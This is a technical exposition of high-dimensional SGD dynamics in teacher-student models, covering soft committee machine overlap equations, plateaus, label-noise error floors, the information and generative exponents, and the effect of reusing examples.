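$$\begin{aligned}\frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt} = {}& -\eta\, v_i\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,\lambda_k\, e\rangle - \eta\, v_k\,\langle g'(\lambda_k)\,\lambda_i\, e\rangle \\ & + \eta^2 v_i v_k\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,g'(\lambda_k)\,e^2\rangle + \eta^2\sigma^2 v_i v_k\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,g'(\lambda_k)\rangle,\end{aligned}$$

where the angle brackets are averages over the Gaussian sums. For sigmoidal units all of these averages have closed forms in $R$, $Q$ and $T$, so a computer can follow the whole training run by integrating a few dozen numbers.

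The terms in $\eta$ come from the drift. Since $e$ contains the teacher's units with a minus sign and the student's with a plus sign, the drift pulls each student unit toward every teacher unit and pushes it away from every student unit, including itself. On their own, these terms describe gradient flow on the population risk.

The $\eta^2$ term with $e^2$ is sampling noise, which again vanishes when the student exactly matches the teacher. The $\eta^2\sigma^2$ term is label noise, which remains even at an exact match and also couples different student units, because the same label error pushes all of them along the same input $x$ in the same step.

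Neither noise term appears in the equation for $R$, because the overlap with a fixed vector changes in proportion to the step, so random changes in opposite directions cancel. The equation for $Q$ contains the squares of these changes, which accumulate. Noise therefore lengthens the student's weight vectors, almost entirely at right angles to the teacher's, which span only $M$ of the $d$ directions. In a nonlinear network, noise also affects $R$ indirectly, because the average in the equation for $R$ depends on $Q$.

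Goldt and colleagues define the error in their update rule as student minus teacher, as here, but they print the drift terms in the equations for $R$ and $Q$ with a plus sign, which is correct only for teacher minus student. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021) print the equations with the minus sign in *Align, then memorise*, a study of an alternative to the usual way of computing gradients. For a single linear unit, the minus sign gives $dR/dt = -\eta(R - T)$, which takes the student to the teacher, whereas a plus sign would drive it away. With the signs corrected in both equations, the same case also gives the one-pass equation for linear regression.

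If the second layer also learns, its output weights follow $dv_i/dt = -\eta_v\langle g(\lambda_i)\,e\rangle$, where $\eta_v$ is that layer's learning rate. This equation has no noise term because the random fluctuations in the updates to a single number such as $v_i$ average out as $d$ grows.

### When the equations are guaranteed

Goldt and colleagues prove that a real run stays within order $1/\sqrt d$ of these equations. The proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise, a starting point with known, bounded overlaps, and that $K$, $M$, $\sigma$ and the learning rates do not grow with $d$. The activation and its first two derivatives must also be bounded. Linear units and ReLU do not meet this condition, so for them the paper relies on agreement between calculation and simulation, or on simulation alone.

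Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, repaired several gaps in that proof, including by showing that the student's weight vectors do not become arbitrarily long during training. Their version requires only a bounded slope of $g$, which linear units and ReLU have. It also requires the right-hand sides of the equations to vary smoothly with the overlaps, and for ReLU this fails when two weight vectors become parallel. A student unit that learns to copy a teacher unit approaches this case, so the theory of ReLU networks still has a gap.

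### The plateau and specialisation

The error in a soft committee machine typically falls in two stages. It drops quickly at first, stays almost constant for a long time (the plateau), and then decays exponentially to its final value.

The plateau appears even with two teacher units and two student units. Let the teacher's weight vectors be at right angles with $T_{11} = T_{22} = 1$, and let all output weights be 1. A student with very small initial weights has an error of 0.67. On the plateau, at small learning rates, the formulas of Refinetti and colleagues give $Q_{ik} = 1/3$ for all pairs of student units and $R_{in} = 1/\sqrt6 \approx 0.41$ for all pairs of student and teacher units. Both student units therefore have the same weight vector, which points halfway between the two teacher vectors. By the error formula above, $E$ is then 0.023, more than 96 per cent below its initial value,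 although neither student unit has yet aligned more closely with one teacher unit than with the other.

Progress stops there because identical units receive identical updates. But any small difference left over from the random start grows. If the first unit shifts slightly towards one teacher vector and the second unit towards the other, so that the overlaps become 0.51 and 0.31, the error falls from 0.023 to 0.021. The plateau is therefore a saddle of the population risk, a point that is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. Once the difference is large enough, each student unit turns towards a single teacher unit, a process called specialisation, and the error drops sharply.

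The student units do not need SGD noise to specialise, though it may affect when they do. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) finds specialisation with the $\eta^2$ terms removed. In its example with two teacher units and ten student units, all ten first turn to the direction halfway between the teacher vectors and then split evenly between them. An earlier paper on the same model, *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), attributes specialisation to the $\eta^2$ terms, but they cannot be the whole explanation because the saddle is a property of the population risk alone.

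The same earlier paper by Goldt and colleagues reports that label noise hardly changes the error curve until the student leaves the plateau. The relative sizes of the label noise and sampling noise terms explain more of this than the factor $\eta^2$, which the paper gives as the reason but which multiplies both terms. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the label noise variance is 0.0001, less than half a per cent of the student's own squared error on the plateau. The student's error becomes small enough for label noise to matter only after specialisation.

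The error curve in this model can therefore flatten before the student has learned all it can. This is not necessarily a failure of SGD. Veiga and colleagues point out that with few examples even an ideal Bayesian learner would be unspecialised, because the data do not yet determine what each unit computes.

### What surplus units cost when only the first layer learns

With exact labels, a student with at least as many units as the teacher eventually reaches zero error. With noisy labels it ends at a floor, as in linear regression. For small learning rates and little label noise, the floor follows from a short calculation. Near an exact match, the output of the network is sensitive to the weights of unit $i$ by the factor $v_i\,g'(\lambda_i)$. The drift that corrects a weight error grows with the square of this factor, and so does the variance that label noise adds. The two effects balance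 when each weight has a variance of $\eta\sigma^2/2$, whatever the sensitivity. The resulting error in the output is

$$E_\infty \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i^2\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)^2\rangle.$$

For one linear unit with output weight 1, the sum is 1 and the floor is $\eta\sigma^2/2$, which matches the earlier formula at small $\eta$.

In a sigmoidal soft committee machine, $M$ student units copy the teacher's units and the other $L$ end up with no net effect on the noiseless output. The mean squared slope $\langle g'^2\rangle$ is $2/(\pi\sqrt3)$ for a unit that has copied a teacher unit and $2/\pi$ for a unit with zero weights. The sum gives

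$$E_\infty \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\left(L + \frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

Goldt and colleagues derived this result by expanding the equations for $R$ and $Q$ around the noiseless solution. With their factor of one half, the result is $\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}(L + M/\sqrt3)$.

The table evaluates it for a teacher with two units, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.01$.

| Student units | Surplus $L$ | Final error | With the factor one half |
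|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | $0.92\times10^{-6}$ |
| 5 | 3 | $6.6\times10^{-6}$ | $3.3\times10^{-6}$ |

Three surplus units multiply the final error by 3.6. Each adds $\sqrt3$ times as much error as a useful unit, because the sigmoid is steepest at zero, where a surplus unit passes on most of its weight fluctuations. Both errors are tiny here because the labels are very accurate. Even the larger error is under 7 per cent of the label noise variance.

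In simulations with 784 inputs, single SGD runs ended at the predicted errors, and the overlaps behaved as assumed in the calculation. With three student units and two teacher units, two student units copied the teacher and the third shrank to zero. With five student units, some of the surplus units formed pairs with opposite weight vectors. The sigmoid is odd, so the outputs of each pair cancel.

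Specialisation does not explain why extra units increase the error, because the same increase occurs with linear units. The output of a linear soft committee machine depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. Each step moves every unit by the same amount, so the sum moves $K$ times as far as a single unit. The model is exactly linear regression with learning rate $\eta K$, and its error floor is $\eta K\sigma^2/(2 - \eta K)$. This floor rises with $K$, even though extra units do not let the model represent anything new. Goldt and colleagues had no formula for ReLU networks, but in their simulations the error again rose with $L$. This happened even though ReLU students spread the teacher's function over all their units instead of shutting some down.

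A smaller learning rate offsets the error added by extra units but requires more training examples. With $\eta = 1/K$, the error still rises with $L$ before levelling off. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, raised the error further in experiments. Larger batches lowered it up to a point, but a student of the teacher's size had the lowest error at every batch size. The result also held when MNIST images of handwritten digits replaced the Gaussian inputs.

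Goldt and colleagues also trained students repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. With $50d$ examples, the best nonlinear student still had as many units as the teacher, but with only $4d$ it had more. The one-pass equations do not apply to repeated examples, so this reversal comes from simulations alone. It limits how far the formula applies in practice, where large networks often train many times on the same data.

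### Training both layers

The cost of extra sigmoidal units turns into a benefit when the output weights learn as well. In one run with two teacher units and five student units, no unit shut down. Two student units specialised to the first teacher unit and three to the second, and in each group the output weights added up to roughly the teacher's output weight. For a single teacher unit with output weight $v^*$ and a small learning rate, the final error is

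$$E_\infty \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2 (v^*)^2}{\sqrt3\,\pi K},$$

again without the factor of one half. Doubling the number of student units halves it.

Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution and interpret it as an average of several estimates of the same teacher unit. Averaging reduces random errors when they are independent, but student units that specialise to the same teacher unit train on the same examples with the same label errors. Goldt and colleagues also assume in their calculation that these units have identical weight vectors, and an average of identical estimates is no better than one of them. The floor formula suggests that the gain comes instead from a smaller sum of squared output weights. When $K$ units share an output weight of $v^*$ equally, each has $v^*/K$ and the squares add up to $(v^*)^2/K$. Each label error then moves the network's output less, as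 if the learning rate were smaller. Goldt and colleagues give this explanation themselves for a soft committee machine with output weights fixed at $1/K$, where the error also falls with $K$.

If extra units help by acting as a smaller learning rate, this also explains why they didn't help linear and ReLU networks, whose final error stayed constant as $K$ grew when both layers learned. The paper suggests that the lack of specialisation may be responsible, but the sum of the $v_i^2$ gives a more direct explanation. In these networks, a unit can double its output weight and halve its first-layer weights without changing what it computes. Starting from small weights, with the same small learning rate in both layers, gradient descent keeps $v_i^2$ close to $Q_{ii}$ for every unit. If several units then together reproduce one teacher unit, their output weights and weight vectors both become smaller,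 and the sum of the $v_i^2$ stays the same. A sigmoidal unit cannot rescale its weights in this way, because its weight vector must keep the teacher's length to reproduce the shape of the curve.

When linear and ReLU students trained both layers from small random weights, SGD missed better solutions. Students with output weights fixed at $1/K$ reached a lower error, and their final weights are also a fixed point of training in both layers. Large sigmoidal students can also remain for a long time on a plateau where too many units have specialised to one teacher unit and too few to another. The error there is only slightly higher than in the denoising solution, so the drift out of it is weak.

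### Which widths and learning rates remove the noise

Whether a wider student has a higher or lower floor depends on how its units are weighted in the output. In the soft committee machine each output weight is 1, and the floor grows with $\eta K$. Veiga and colleagues instead divide each network's output by its number of units, so the student's output weights are $v_i = 1/K$. The drift terms in the equation for $Q$ are then proportional to $\eta/K$ and the noise terms to $(\eta/K)^2$. The ratio of noise to drift is therefore of order $\eta/K$, and the floor shrinks in proportion to this ratio.

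If the learning rate $\eta$ and the width $K$ vary as powers of the input dimension $d$, the terms that remain in the equations as $d$ grows depend only on the ratio $\eta/K$.

| $\eta/K$ as $d$ grows | What remains in the equations | Result with noisy labels | Order of examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls to zero | drift | error can tend to zero | $dK/\eta$ |
| stays constant | drift and noise | error ends at a floor | $d$ |
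| grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$ | noise | $R$ stays at its initial value | no learning |
| grows faster than $\sqrt d$ | no guaranteed equations | unknown | unknown |

The 1995 work and that of Goldt and colleagues belong to the second row. In the third row the weights keep moving, but the kicks lengthen the student's weight vectors too quickly for the pull towards the teacher to take effect.

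Simulations with eight student units and four teacher units support the first row. When the learning rate was proportional to $d^{-1/2}$, the predicted exponent for the final error was $-0.5$, and the fitted exponents were $-0.46$, $-0.49$ and $-0.50$ at three levels of label noise. When the learning rate was proportional to $d^{-1/4}$, the predicted exponent was $-0.25$, and the fit was less close, with exponents of $-0.20$, $-0.30$ and $-0.20$.

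Reducing $\eta/K$ by a factor of 100 lowers the floor by the same factor but requires 100 times as many training examples. Veiga and colleagues therefore recommend staying in the first row but close to its border with the second. In this calculation, increasing the width has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so a very wide student can avoid the noise even at a fixed learning rate. However, the number of overlaps grows roughly as $K^2$, and students whose width grows with the input dimension need a different description.

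Arnaboldi and colleagues show that the ratio $\eta/K$ of learning rate to width determines whether noise remains in the deterministic equations for the overlaps. How far a single run deviates from these equations depends on $\eta/(Kd)$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Over a fixed stretch of training, the deviation is at most of order $\sqrt{\eta/(Kd)}$, so it is small if the dimension is large, the width is large or the learning rate is small. The equations can therefore be accurate even in low dimension. For example, with ten units, five inputs and $\eta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.03.

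When $\eta/K$ is small, the equations do not depend on the input dimension $d$. Two students with the same initial overlaps then follow the same error curve, whether they have five inputs or a thousand. Dimension still affects training through the starting point, because a random start gives each student unit a normalised overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with each teacher unit. If the initial overlaps are exactly zero, sigmoidal students reach the plateau but never specialise, and for some other activations, such as $g(u) = u^2$, the overlap with the teacher never grows.

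## Finding a single hidden direction from a random start

A random start gives the student almost no overlap with the teacher, so training begins with a search that makes the overlap substantial. The number of examples this takes ranges from about $d$ to a high power of $d$, depending on the teacher's function.

Let the teacher be a single-index model,

$$y = g(x\cdot\theta^*) + z,$$

where $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so that the projection $x\cdot\theta^*$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The running example is phase retrieval, $g(u) = u^2$. The name comes from imaging, where a detector records the intensity of a wave and loses its phase. The student predicts $g(x\cdot\theta)$ with the same $g$, and we rescale $\theta$ to length $\sqrt d$ after every step, as most of the proofs do. Only the direction is then left to learn.

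The overlap is $m = \theta\cdot\theta^*/d$. A sum of $d$ random products is typically about $\sqrt d$ in size, so a random start gives an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.032 for $d = 1{,}000$. In phase retrieval the generalisation error is $4(1-m^2)$, which at this overlap is 0.1 per cent below its maximum. The sign of $m$ does not matter in phase retrieval, because $\theta$ and $-\theta$ give the same predictions. For other functions it can matter, and the results below then assume that $m$ starts positive. Below, $k$ is an exponent and $n$ is the number of examples used so far.

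### The information exponent

Hermite polynomials make the dependence on $g$ explicit. The first few are $\mathrm{He}_0 = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1 = u$, $\mathrm{He}_2 = u^2 - 1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3 = u^3 - 3u$. If $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $m$, the average of $\mathrm{He}_i(u)\,\mathrm{He}_j(v)$ is zero for $i \neq j$ and $j!\,m^j$ for $i = j$. Any reasonable function is a sum of these polynomials, $g = \sum_j (c_j/j!)\,\mathrm{He}_j$, with coefficients $c_j = \langle g(u)\,\mathrm{He}_j(u)\rangle$. The student's and the teacher's projections have correlation $m$, so the generalisation error is

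$$E = 2\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{c_j^2}{j!}\,(1 - m^j).$$

When $m$ is small, the lowest power of $m$ dominates. The information exponent $k$ is the smallest $j \ge 1$ with $c_j \neq 0$. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced it more generally, as the degree of the first non-constant term in the expansion of the population loss around $m = 0$.

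Linear units, sigmoids and ReLU have $k = 1$. Phase retrieval has $k = 2$, since $u^2 = \mathrm{He}_2 + 1$, and so does its variant $g(u) = |u|$. A small change in the function can change the exponent abruptly. For example, $u^3$ has $k = 1$, but $u^3 - 3u$ has $k = 3$, because subtracting $3u$ removes the linear Hermite component.

### Drift and noise of the overlap

The average SGD step follows the slope of the error. When the overlap $m$ is small, the step raises it by $(\eta/d)\,a\,m^{k-1}$, where $a = c_k^2/(k-1)!$. This drift is present from the start if $k = 1$, but if $k \geq 2$ the student needs some overlap before the drift can add to it.

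The random part of the step works against this. As in the two-layer networks, it lengthens the weight vector almost entirely at right angles to the teacher. Let $b$ be the mean of $\ell^2$ near $m = 0$, where $\ell$ is the loss derivative. One step adds about $\eta^2 b$ to the squared length of $\theta$, and rescaling $\theta$ to length $\sqrt d$ then shrinks the overlap by the factor $1 - \eta^2 b/2d$. With $t = n/d$, the two effects together give

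$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx \eta\, a\, m^{k-1} - \frac{\eta^2 b}{2}\, m.$$

*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) has the same second-order term in its proof sketch. The term's importance depends on $k$.

For $k = 1$, the shrinkage is negligible at the start, and a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to reach a substantial overlap.

For $k = 2$ both terms are proportional to $m$, so the learning rate only has to stay below a fixed limit. In phase retrieval $a = 4$ and $b = 48 + 4\sigma^2$. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, derived the equation for all values of $m$. In the time unit used here it reads

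$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\, m\left[4(1-6\eta)(1-m^2) - 2\eta\sigma^2\right].$$

Without label noise, the overlap grows only if $\eta$ is below $1/6$. It grows fastest at $\eta = 1/12$, where it initially grows as $e^{t/6}$. Reaching $m = 0.5$ from $1/\sqrt d$ then takes about $3d\ln d$ examples when $d$ is very large. For $d = 1{,}000$, the equation gives about 17,400 examples.

For $k \ge 3$ the drift is much weaker than the shrinkage when $m$ is small, unless the learning rate is small too. At $m = 1/\sqrt d$ the condition is

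$$\eta < \frac{2a}{b}\, d^{-(k-2)/2}.$$

Take $g(u) = u^3 - 3u$ with exact labels. Then $a = 18$ and $b = 3{,}456$, and at $d = 1{,}000$ the learning rate has to start below about 0.0003. If the student always uses the best rate for its current overlap, $\eta = (a/b)\,m^{k-2}$, the equation becomes $dm/dt = (a^2/2b)\,m^{2k-3}$, and the search takes about

$$n \approx \frac{b}{a^2(k-2)}\; d^{\,k-1}$$

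examples. For the cubic this is roughly $10.7\,d^2$, or 10.7 million at $d = 1{,}000$.

The search needs this many examples partly because the loss is flat and partly because of the noise. With the drift alone and a fixed learning rate, it would take on the order of $d^{k/2}$ examples, about 32,000 for a cubic. The noise requires a learning rate smaller by a factor of $d^{(k-2)/2}$, which raises the total to $d^{k-1}$.

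### How many examples the search takes

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved these orders for one-pass SGD on the sphere. The last column leaves out constants.

| Exponent $k$ | Example of $g(u)$ | Order of examples | At $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u$, ReLU, sigmoid | $d$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $u^2$, $\lvert u\rvert$ | $d\log d$ | 6,900 |
| 3 | $u^3 - 3u$ | $d^2$ | 1 million |
| 4 | $u^4 - 6u^2 + 3$ | $d^3$ | 1 billion |

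With far fewer examples than this, the overlap stays near zero throughout training. With $\log d$ times this number for $k = 2$, or $(\log d)^2$ times this number for $k \ge 3$, the overlap converges to 1 at a suitable learning rate. For $k \ge 3$, the result that the overlap stays near zero also assumes a small learning rate. For rates that stay fixed as $d$ grows, the paper rules out success only up to order $d^{k/2}$ examples.

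*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) removes the restriction to the sphere and the requirement of a very small learning rate. Its lower bound for ordinary SGD is again of order $d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$, up to logarithms, and covers networks of any depth whose first layer is linear, provided that rare, very large gradients do not dominate training. The proof compares SGD with a random walk. Each update to a first-layer unit is a multiple of the current input. If those multiples carry almost no information about the teacher, the weights are close to a sum of random vectors, whose overlap with any fixed direction stays near $1/\sqrt d$ however many are added.

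Ben Arous and colleagues prove that once the overlap has reached some fixed value, SGD needs only a number of examples proportional to $d$ to bring it close to 1, whatever the exponent. They conclude that for $k \ge 2$, SGD uses almost all of the data to reach that fixed value. In their simulations with $d = 3{,}000$, they gave SGD 300,000 examples for phase retrieval and 90 million for the cubic when it started at random. Starting from $m = 0.5$, SGD converged rapidly for both functions, within runs of 1.5 million examples.

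For phase retrieval, though, the search takes almost all the examples only when $d$ is extremely large. At $\eta = 1/12$ and without label noise, the search to $m = 0.5$ takes $17.4d$ examples when $d$ is a thousand and $38d$ when $d$ is a million. Going from $m = 0.5$ to $m = 0.95$ takes another $10d$, so the search takes 64 and 79 per cent of the total. With $k = 3$, the search takes almost all the examples at much smaller $d$. For the cubic at $d = 1{,}000$, with the best learning rate throughout, the search takes about $10{,}700d$ examples, and going from $m = 0.5$ to $m = 0.95$ takes only about $90d$ more.

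When Arnaboldi and colleagues gave the student many hidden units to learn the same phase retrieval teacher, the extra units shortened the search by at most a constant factor.

A student whose function $h$ differs from the teacher's function $g$ can do much worse. The drift then depends on the products of their Hermite coefficients. A linear student of a quadratic teacher has a flat population loss, so it wanders around the sphere. Ben Arous and colleagues also give a case where the loss at overlap $m$ is $-m^2 + m^4$ plus a constant. The student then finds the direction about as fast as in phase retrieval, but stops at an overlap of $1/\sqrt2$.

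### Randomness near the starting point

The deterministic equations of the previous sections describe the search for the hidden direction poorly. In the limit $d \to \infty$, a random start has overlap $m = 0$, and for $k \ge 2$ the overlap remains zero at any fixed time $t$. Escaping from near $m = 0$ takes a time that grows with $d$, and the initial overlap is so small that the random part of each step matters.

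Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, handle this by magnifying the neighbourhood of the starting point. They follow $\tilde m = \sqrt d\, m$, which is of order 1 at a random start, and prove that such rescaled quantities can have a stochastic differential equation as their limit. Their worked example is a matrix problem, in which each observation is a hidden rank-one matrix of strength $\lambda$ plus Gaussian noise, and SGD has to find the direction of the hidden matrix. After a short initial period the rescaled overlap follows

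$$d\tilde m = 4(\lambda - 1)\,\tilde m\,dt + 2\sqrt2\,dB,$$

where $B$ is a Brownian motion. For $\lambda$ below 1 the drift keeps returning the overlap to zero. Above 1 it drives the overlap away from zero, in whichever direction the random kicks have happened to push it.

The same calculation for phase retrieval, with exact labels and $\eta = 1/12$, gives

$$d\tilde m = \tfrac16\,\tilde m\,dt + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,dB.$$

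Its solution is soon approximately $e^{t/6}(\tilde m_0 + Z)$, where $\tilde m_0$ is the random starting value and $Z$ is an independent standard Gaussian variable that represents the accumulated early noise. Since $\tilde m_0$ also has variance 1, the first few multiples of $d$ examples affect when the student escapes and which sign it ends up with as much as the initial weights do. Two runs from the same random start can therefore separate visibly, whereas runs that start at $m = 0.5$ stay close to a single curve.

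These kicks shift the search time by an amount of order $d$, which is small next to $d\log d$ when $d$ is very large. Arnaboldi and colleagues computed the leading random corrections to the escape time in phase retrieval and found that they do not help the student escape. The deterministic equation, started from a small nonzero overlap, gives a good estimate of the escape time.

For $k \ge 3$ and a fixed learning rate, the useful drift disappears from the rescaled equation. Only the shrinkage and the noise remain, so the overlap fluctuates around zero at the scale $1/\sqrt d$.

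### What additive label noise changes

Label noise enters the search only through $b$, and so it changes constants. In phase retrieval the best learning rate is $1/(12+\sigma^2)$, and the early growth rate is then $2/(12+\sigma^2)$. The number of examples for the search rises by a factor of $1 + \sigma^2/12$ to leading order. Doubling it would take a noise variance of 12, six times the variance of the noiseless labels. Label noise also lowers the highest usable learning rate to $2/(12+\sigma^2)$, and after the search it leaves an error floor of $2\eta\sigma^2/(1-6\eta)$. (Arnaboldi and colleagues put a factor one half in the error, so their floor is half as large.)

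Mean-zero label errors leave the information exponent unchanged, because it depends only on the average label for a given input. Ben Arous and colleagues assume that the errors are independent of the inputs, have mean zero, and have a finite moment slightly above the fourth. The error variance $\sigma^2$ must also stay fixed as $d$ grows. If it grew with $d$, so would $b$, and the count would increase by more than a constant. Errors that depend on the label can do more harm. For example, flipping the sign of each label with probability one half makes the average label zero for every input, so the expected gradient of one-pass SGD with squared loss contains no information about the hidden direction.

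### Inputs with unequal variances

All of these counts assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. Real inputs rarely do, and unequal variances can make the search much shorter. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, study phase retrieval when the variance of the $i$-th input direction is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, and the variances sum to 1. They analyse gradient flow on the population loss, which removes the sampling noise that affects the counts above. They also set label noise to zero, which doesn't change the gradient flow because label noise only adds a constant to the population loss.

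The student escapes in a time of order $\log d$. If all directions had equal variance, it would need order $d\log d$ in the same units, because each direction would have a variance of only $1/d$, which slows the flow. A steeper power law makes the escape faster because a few strong directions carry most of the signal, and the student finds those first.

After the escape, the prediction error falls as the student learns the strong directions, while the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's weights hardly changes. That difference begins to fall substantially only in a third phase, when the student slowly learns directions in which the inputs barely vary. A low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that the student's weights are close to the teacher's. Unequal variances also make the mathematics harder. Two numbers describe the whole trajectory when the variances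 are equal, but with unequal variances the equation for each overlap involves another overlap weighted more heavily towards the strong directions, so the chain of equations never closes.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) uses synthetic, image-like inputs whose relevant information is entirely in the phases of their Fourier components. With equal variances, one-pass SGD needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn this information. The paper shows that with a power-law spectrum, neural networks can learn it from a number of examples nearly linear in $d$. These inputs are not Gaussian, so the result is evidence that the speed-up is not specific to phase retrieval. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026) studies a quadratic teacher and inputs with a few unusually strong directions, and finds faster learning when the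 updates take the matrix structure of the weights into account.

### Smoothing the loss

The count $d^{k-1}$ is a property of one-pass SGD and can be much higher than the problem requires. Damian and colleagues keep the one-pass setting but, at each step, replace the loss at $\theta$ with its average over randomly displaced students. Each displaced student is obtained by moving $\theta$ in a random direction perpendicular to it, by $\lambda$ times its length, and then rescaling the result.

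For $k = 3$ the benefit shows in a short calculation. The signal in the loss is proportional to $m^3$, with slope $3m^2$, which is only $3/d$ at a random start. A displaced student has overlap $(m + \lambda\zeta)/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, where $\zeta$ is random with variance about $1/d$. The average of its cube is

$$\frac{m^3 + 3m\lambda^2/d}{(1+\lambda^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The denominator has little effect because it weakens signal and sampling noise about equally. The numerator now has a term linear in $m$ with slope $3\lambda^2/d$, which at the start is larger than the original slope by a factor of $\lambda^2$.

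In general, smoothing reduces the search to order $d^{k-1}\lambda^{-(2k-4)}$, and the proof allows $\lambda$ up to $d^{1/4}$. At that value the count is $d^{k/2}$, or about 32,000 for $k = 3$ and $d = 1{,}000$ where plain SGD needs a million. This equals the lower bound for correlational methods, which use the labels only in averages of the form $y\,h(x)$. (The bound assumes that such averages have errors of the size expected from $n$ random examples, so its translation into a number of examples is heuristic.)

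Damian and colleagues took the idea of smoothing from work on minibatch noise, which can have a similar averaging effect over many steps. But their algorithm smooths explicitly, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary SGD reaches $d^{k/2}$ by itself.

These counts also don't apply when the student chooses its own inputs. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the information exponent no longer predicts how well SGD performs in this interactive setting.

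### Using an example twice

In one-pass SGD with squared loss, the label enters each update linearly, as $y$ times a function of the input, so a teacher is hard to find if its labels are uncorrelated with simple functions of the projection. Transforming the labels nonlinearly can remove this difficulty.

In the earlier example $y = u^3 - 3u$, where $u$ is the teacher's projection, the average of $uy$ is $3 - 3 = 0$, and the average of $uy^2$ is zero by symmetry. But the average of $uy^3$ is 324, so a student trained on $y^3$ would face a problem with exponent 1. Cubing helps because $y$ stays between $-2$ and $2$ when $u$ is between $-2$ and $2$, so any label above 2 must come from a projection above 2. Large labels therefore reveal the sign of the projection, even though labels and projections are uncorrelated overall.

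*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. For this cubic, the generative exponent is 1 and the information exponent is 3. For phase retrieval, both are 2, because any function of $u^2$ is even in $u$ and so has no linear part.

SGD can perform such a transformation without changing the labels, by using an example twice. The first step moves the student's projection on that example from $x\cdot\theta$ to about $x\cdot\theta - \eta_1\ell$, where $\eta_1$ is the learning rate of that step. Since $\ell$ contains $y$, the gradient at the second step is a nonlinear function of $y$. For a polynomial student, it contains $y^2$, $y^3$ and further powers. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, credit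 this approach to 2024 papers by Dandi and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. With two consecutive steps on each example, SGD needs on the order of $d^{\max(p-1,\,1)}$ examples, up to logarithms, where $p$ is the generative exponent. For the cubic at $d = 1{,}000$, this reduces the number of examples from a million to a thousand, before constants and logarithms. For any polynomial teacher, the number of examples needed is nearly linear in $d$.

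Whether this works depends on the learning rate. The term with $y^j$ carries a factor of $\eta_1^{\,j-1}$, so if $\eta_1$ shrinks fast enough as $d$ grows, the higher powers are too weak to help. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that the count then moves from the order set by the generative exponent back to $d^{k-1}$. Full-batch gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, so the same effect may explain why its best known guarantees still depend on the information exponent, even though it reuses every example at every moment.

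Training can also produce a nonlinear function of the label without reuse. Tsiolis and colleagues train a two-layer network by updating the output weights first, with a large learning rate, and then the hidden weights. The label therefore enters the hidden-weight update as $y^2$. The square of the cubic has exponent 2, so this algorithm can also find the teacher with an almost linear number of examples.

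The transformation in this example still works when the labels have additive noise. If $z$ is independent of the input and has mean zero, the average of $u(y+z)^3$ is still 324, because each extra term contains a factor whose average is zero. Noise makes the estimate of that average less precise, but this again increases the number of samples needed only by a constant factor, as long as the noise variance stays fixed. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that functions with the same generative exponent of 2 can behave differently when the noise is very large. Efficient algorithms can still learn some of these functions, but for others they start to need more data than is sufficient in principle.

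Ordinary multi-pass SGD reuses an example whenever the random draw repeats it. Fan and Wang show that these repeats can be enough for SGD to start learning the hidden direction. With $n$ proportional to $d$ and $k \ge 2$, one-pass SGD keeps an overlap of zero in the high-dimensional limit. If the generative exponent is 1, multi-pass SGD with a learning rate that does not shrink reaches a nonzero overlap within any fixed fraction of the first epoch, for almost any student activation from a suitable family. At first the overlap grows as the square of the elapsed time, as does the number of examples drawn twice.

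## Nonlinear models trained repeatedly on the same data

Reusing examples can help a student recover the teacher, but it also lets the student fit the errors in the labels. For a linear student, the Volterra equations describe both effects. For a nonlinear student, the theory must track more than the overlaps between student and teacher, because these no longer determine the average next step once examples are reused.

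### Why the overlaps are not enough

The overlap equations for one-pass SGD rely on the student's weights being independent of the next input. Reuse removes this independence.

When SGD with a batch size of one draws example $i$, it adds $-\eta x_i\ell_i$ to the weights. Since $|x_i|^2$ is close to 1, the student's prediction on this example changes by about $-\eta\ell_i$. The prediction on any other example typically changes by only about $\eta\ell_i/\sqrt d$, or 3 per cent as much when $d = 1{,}024$. When SGD draws example $i$ again, the prediction still contains much of the earlier correction, which includes the label error $z_i$.

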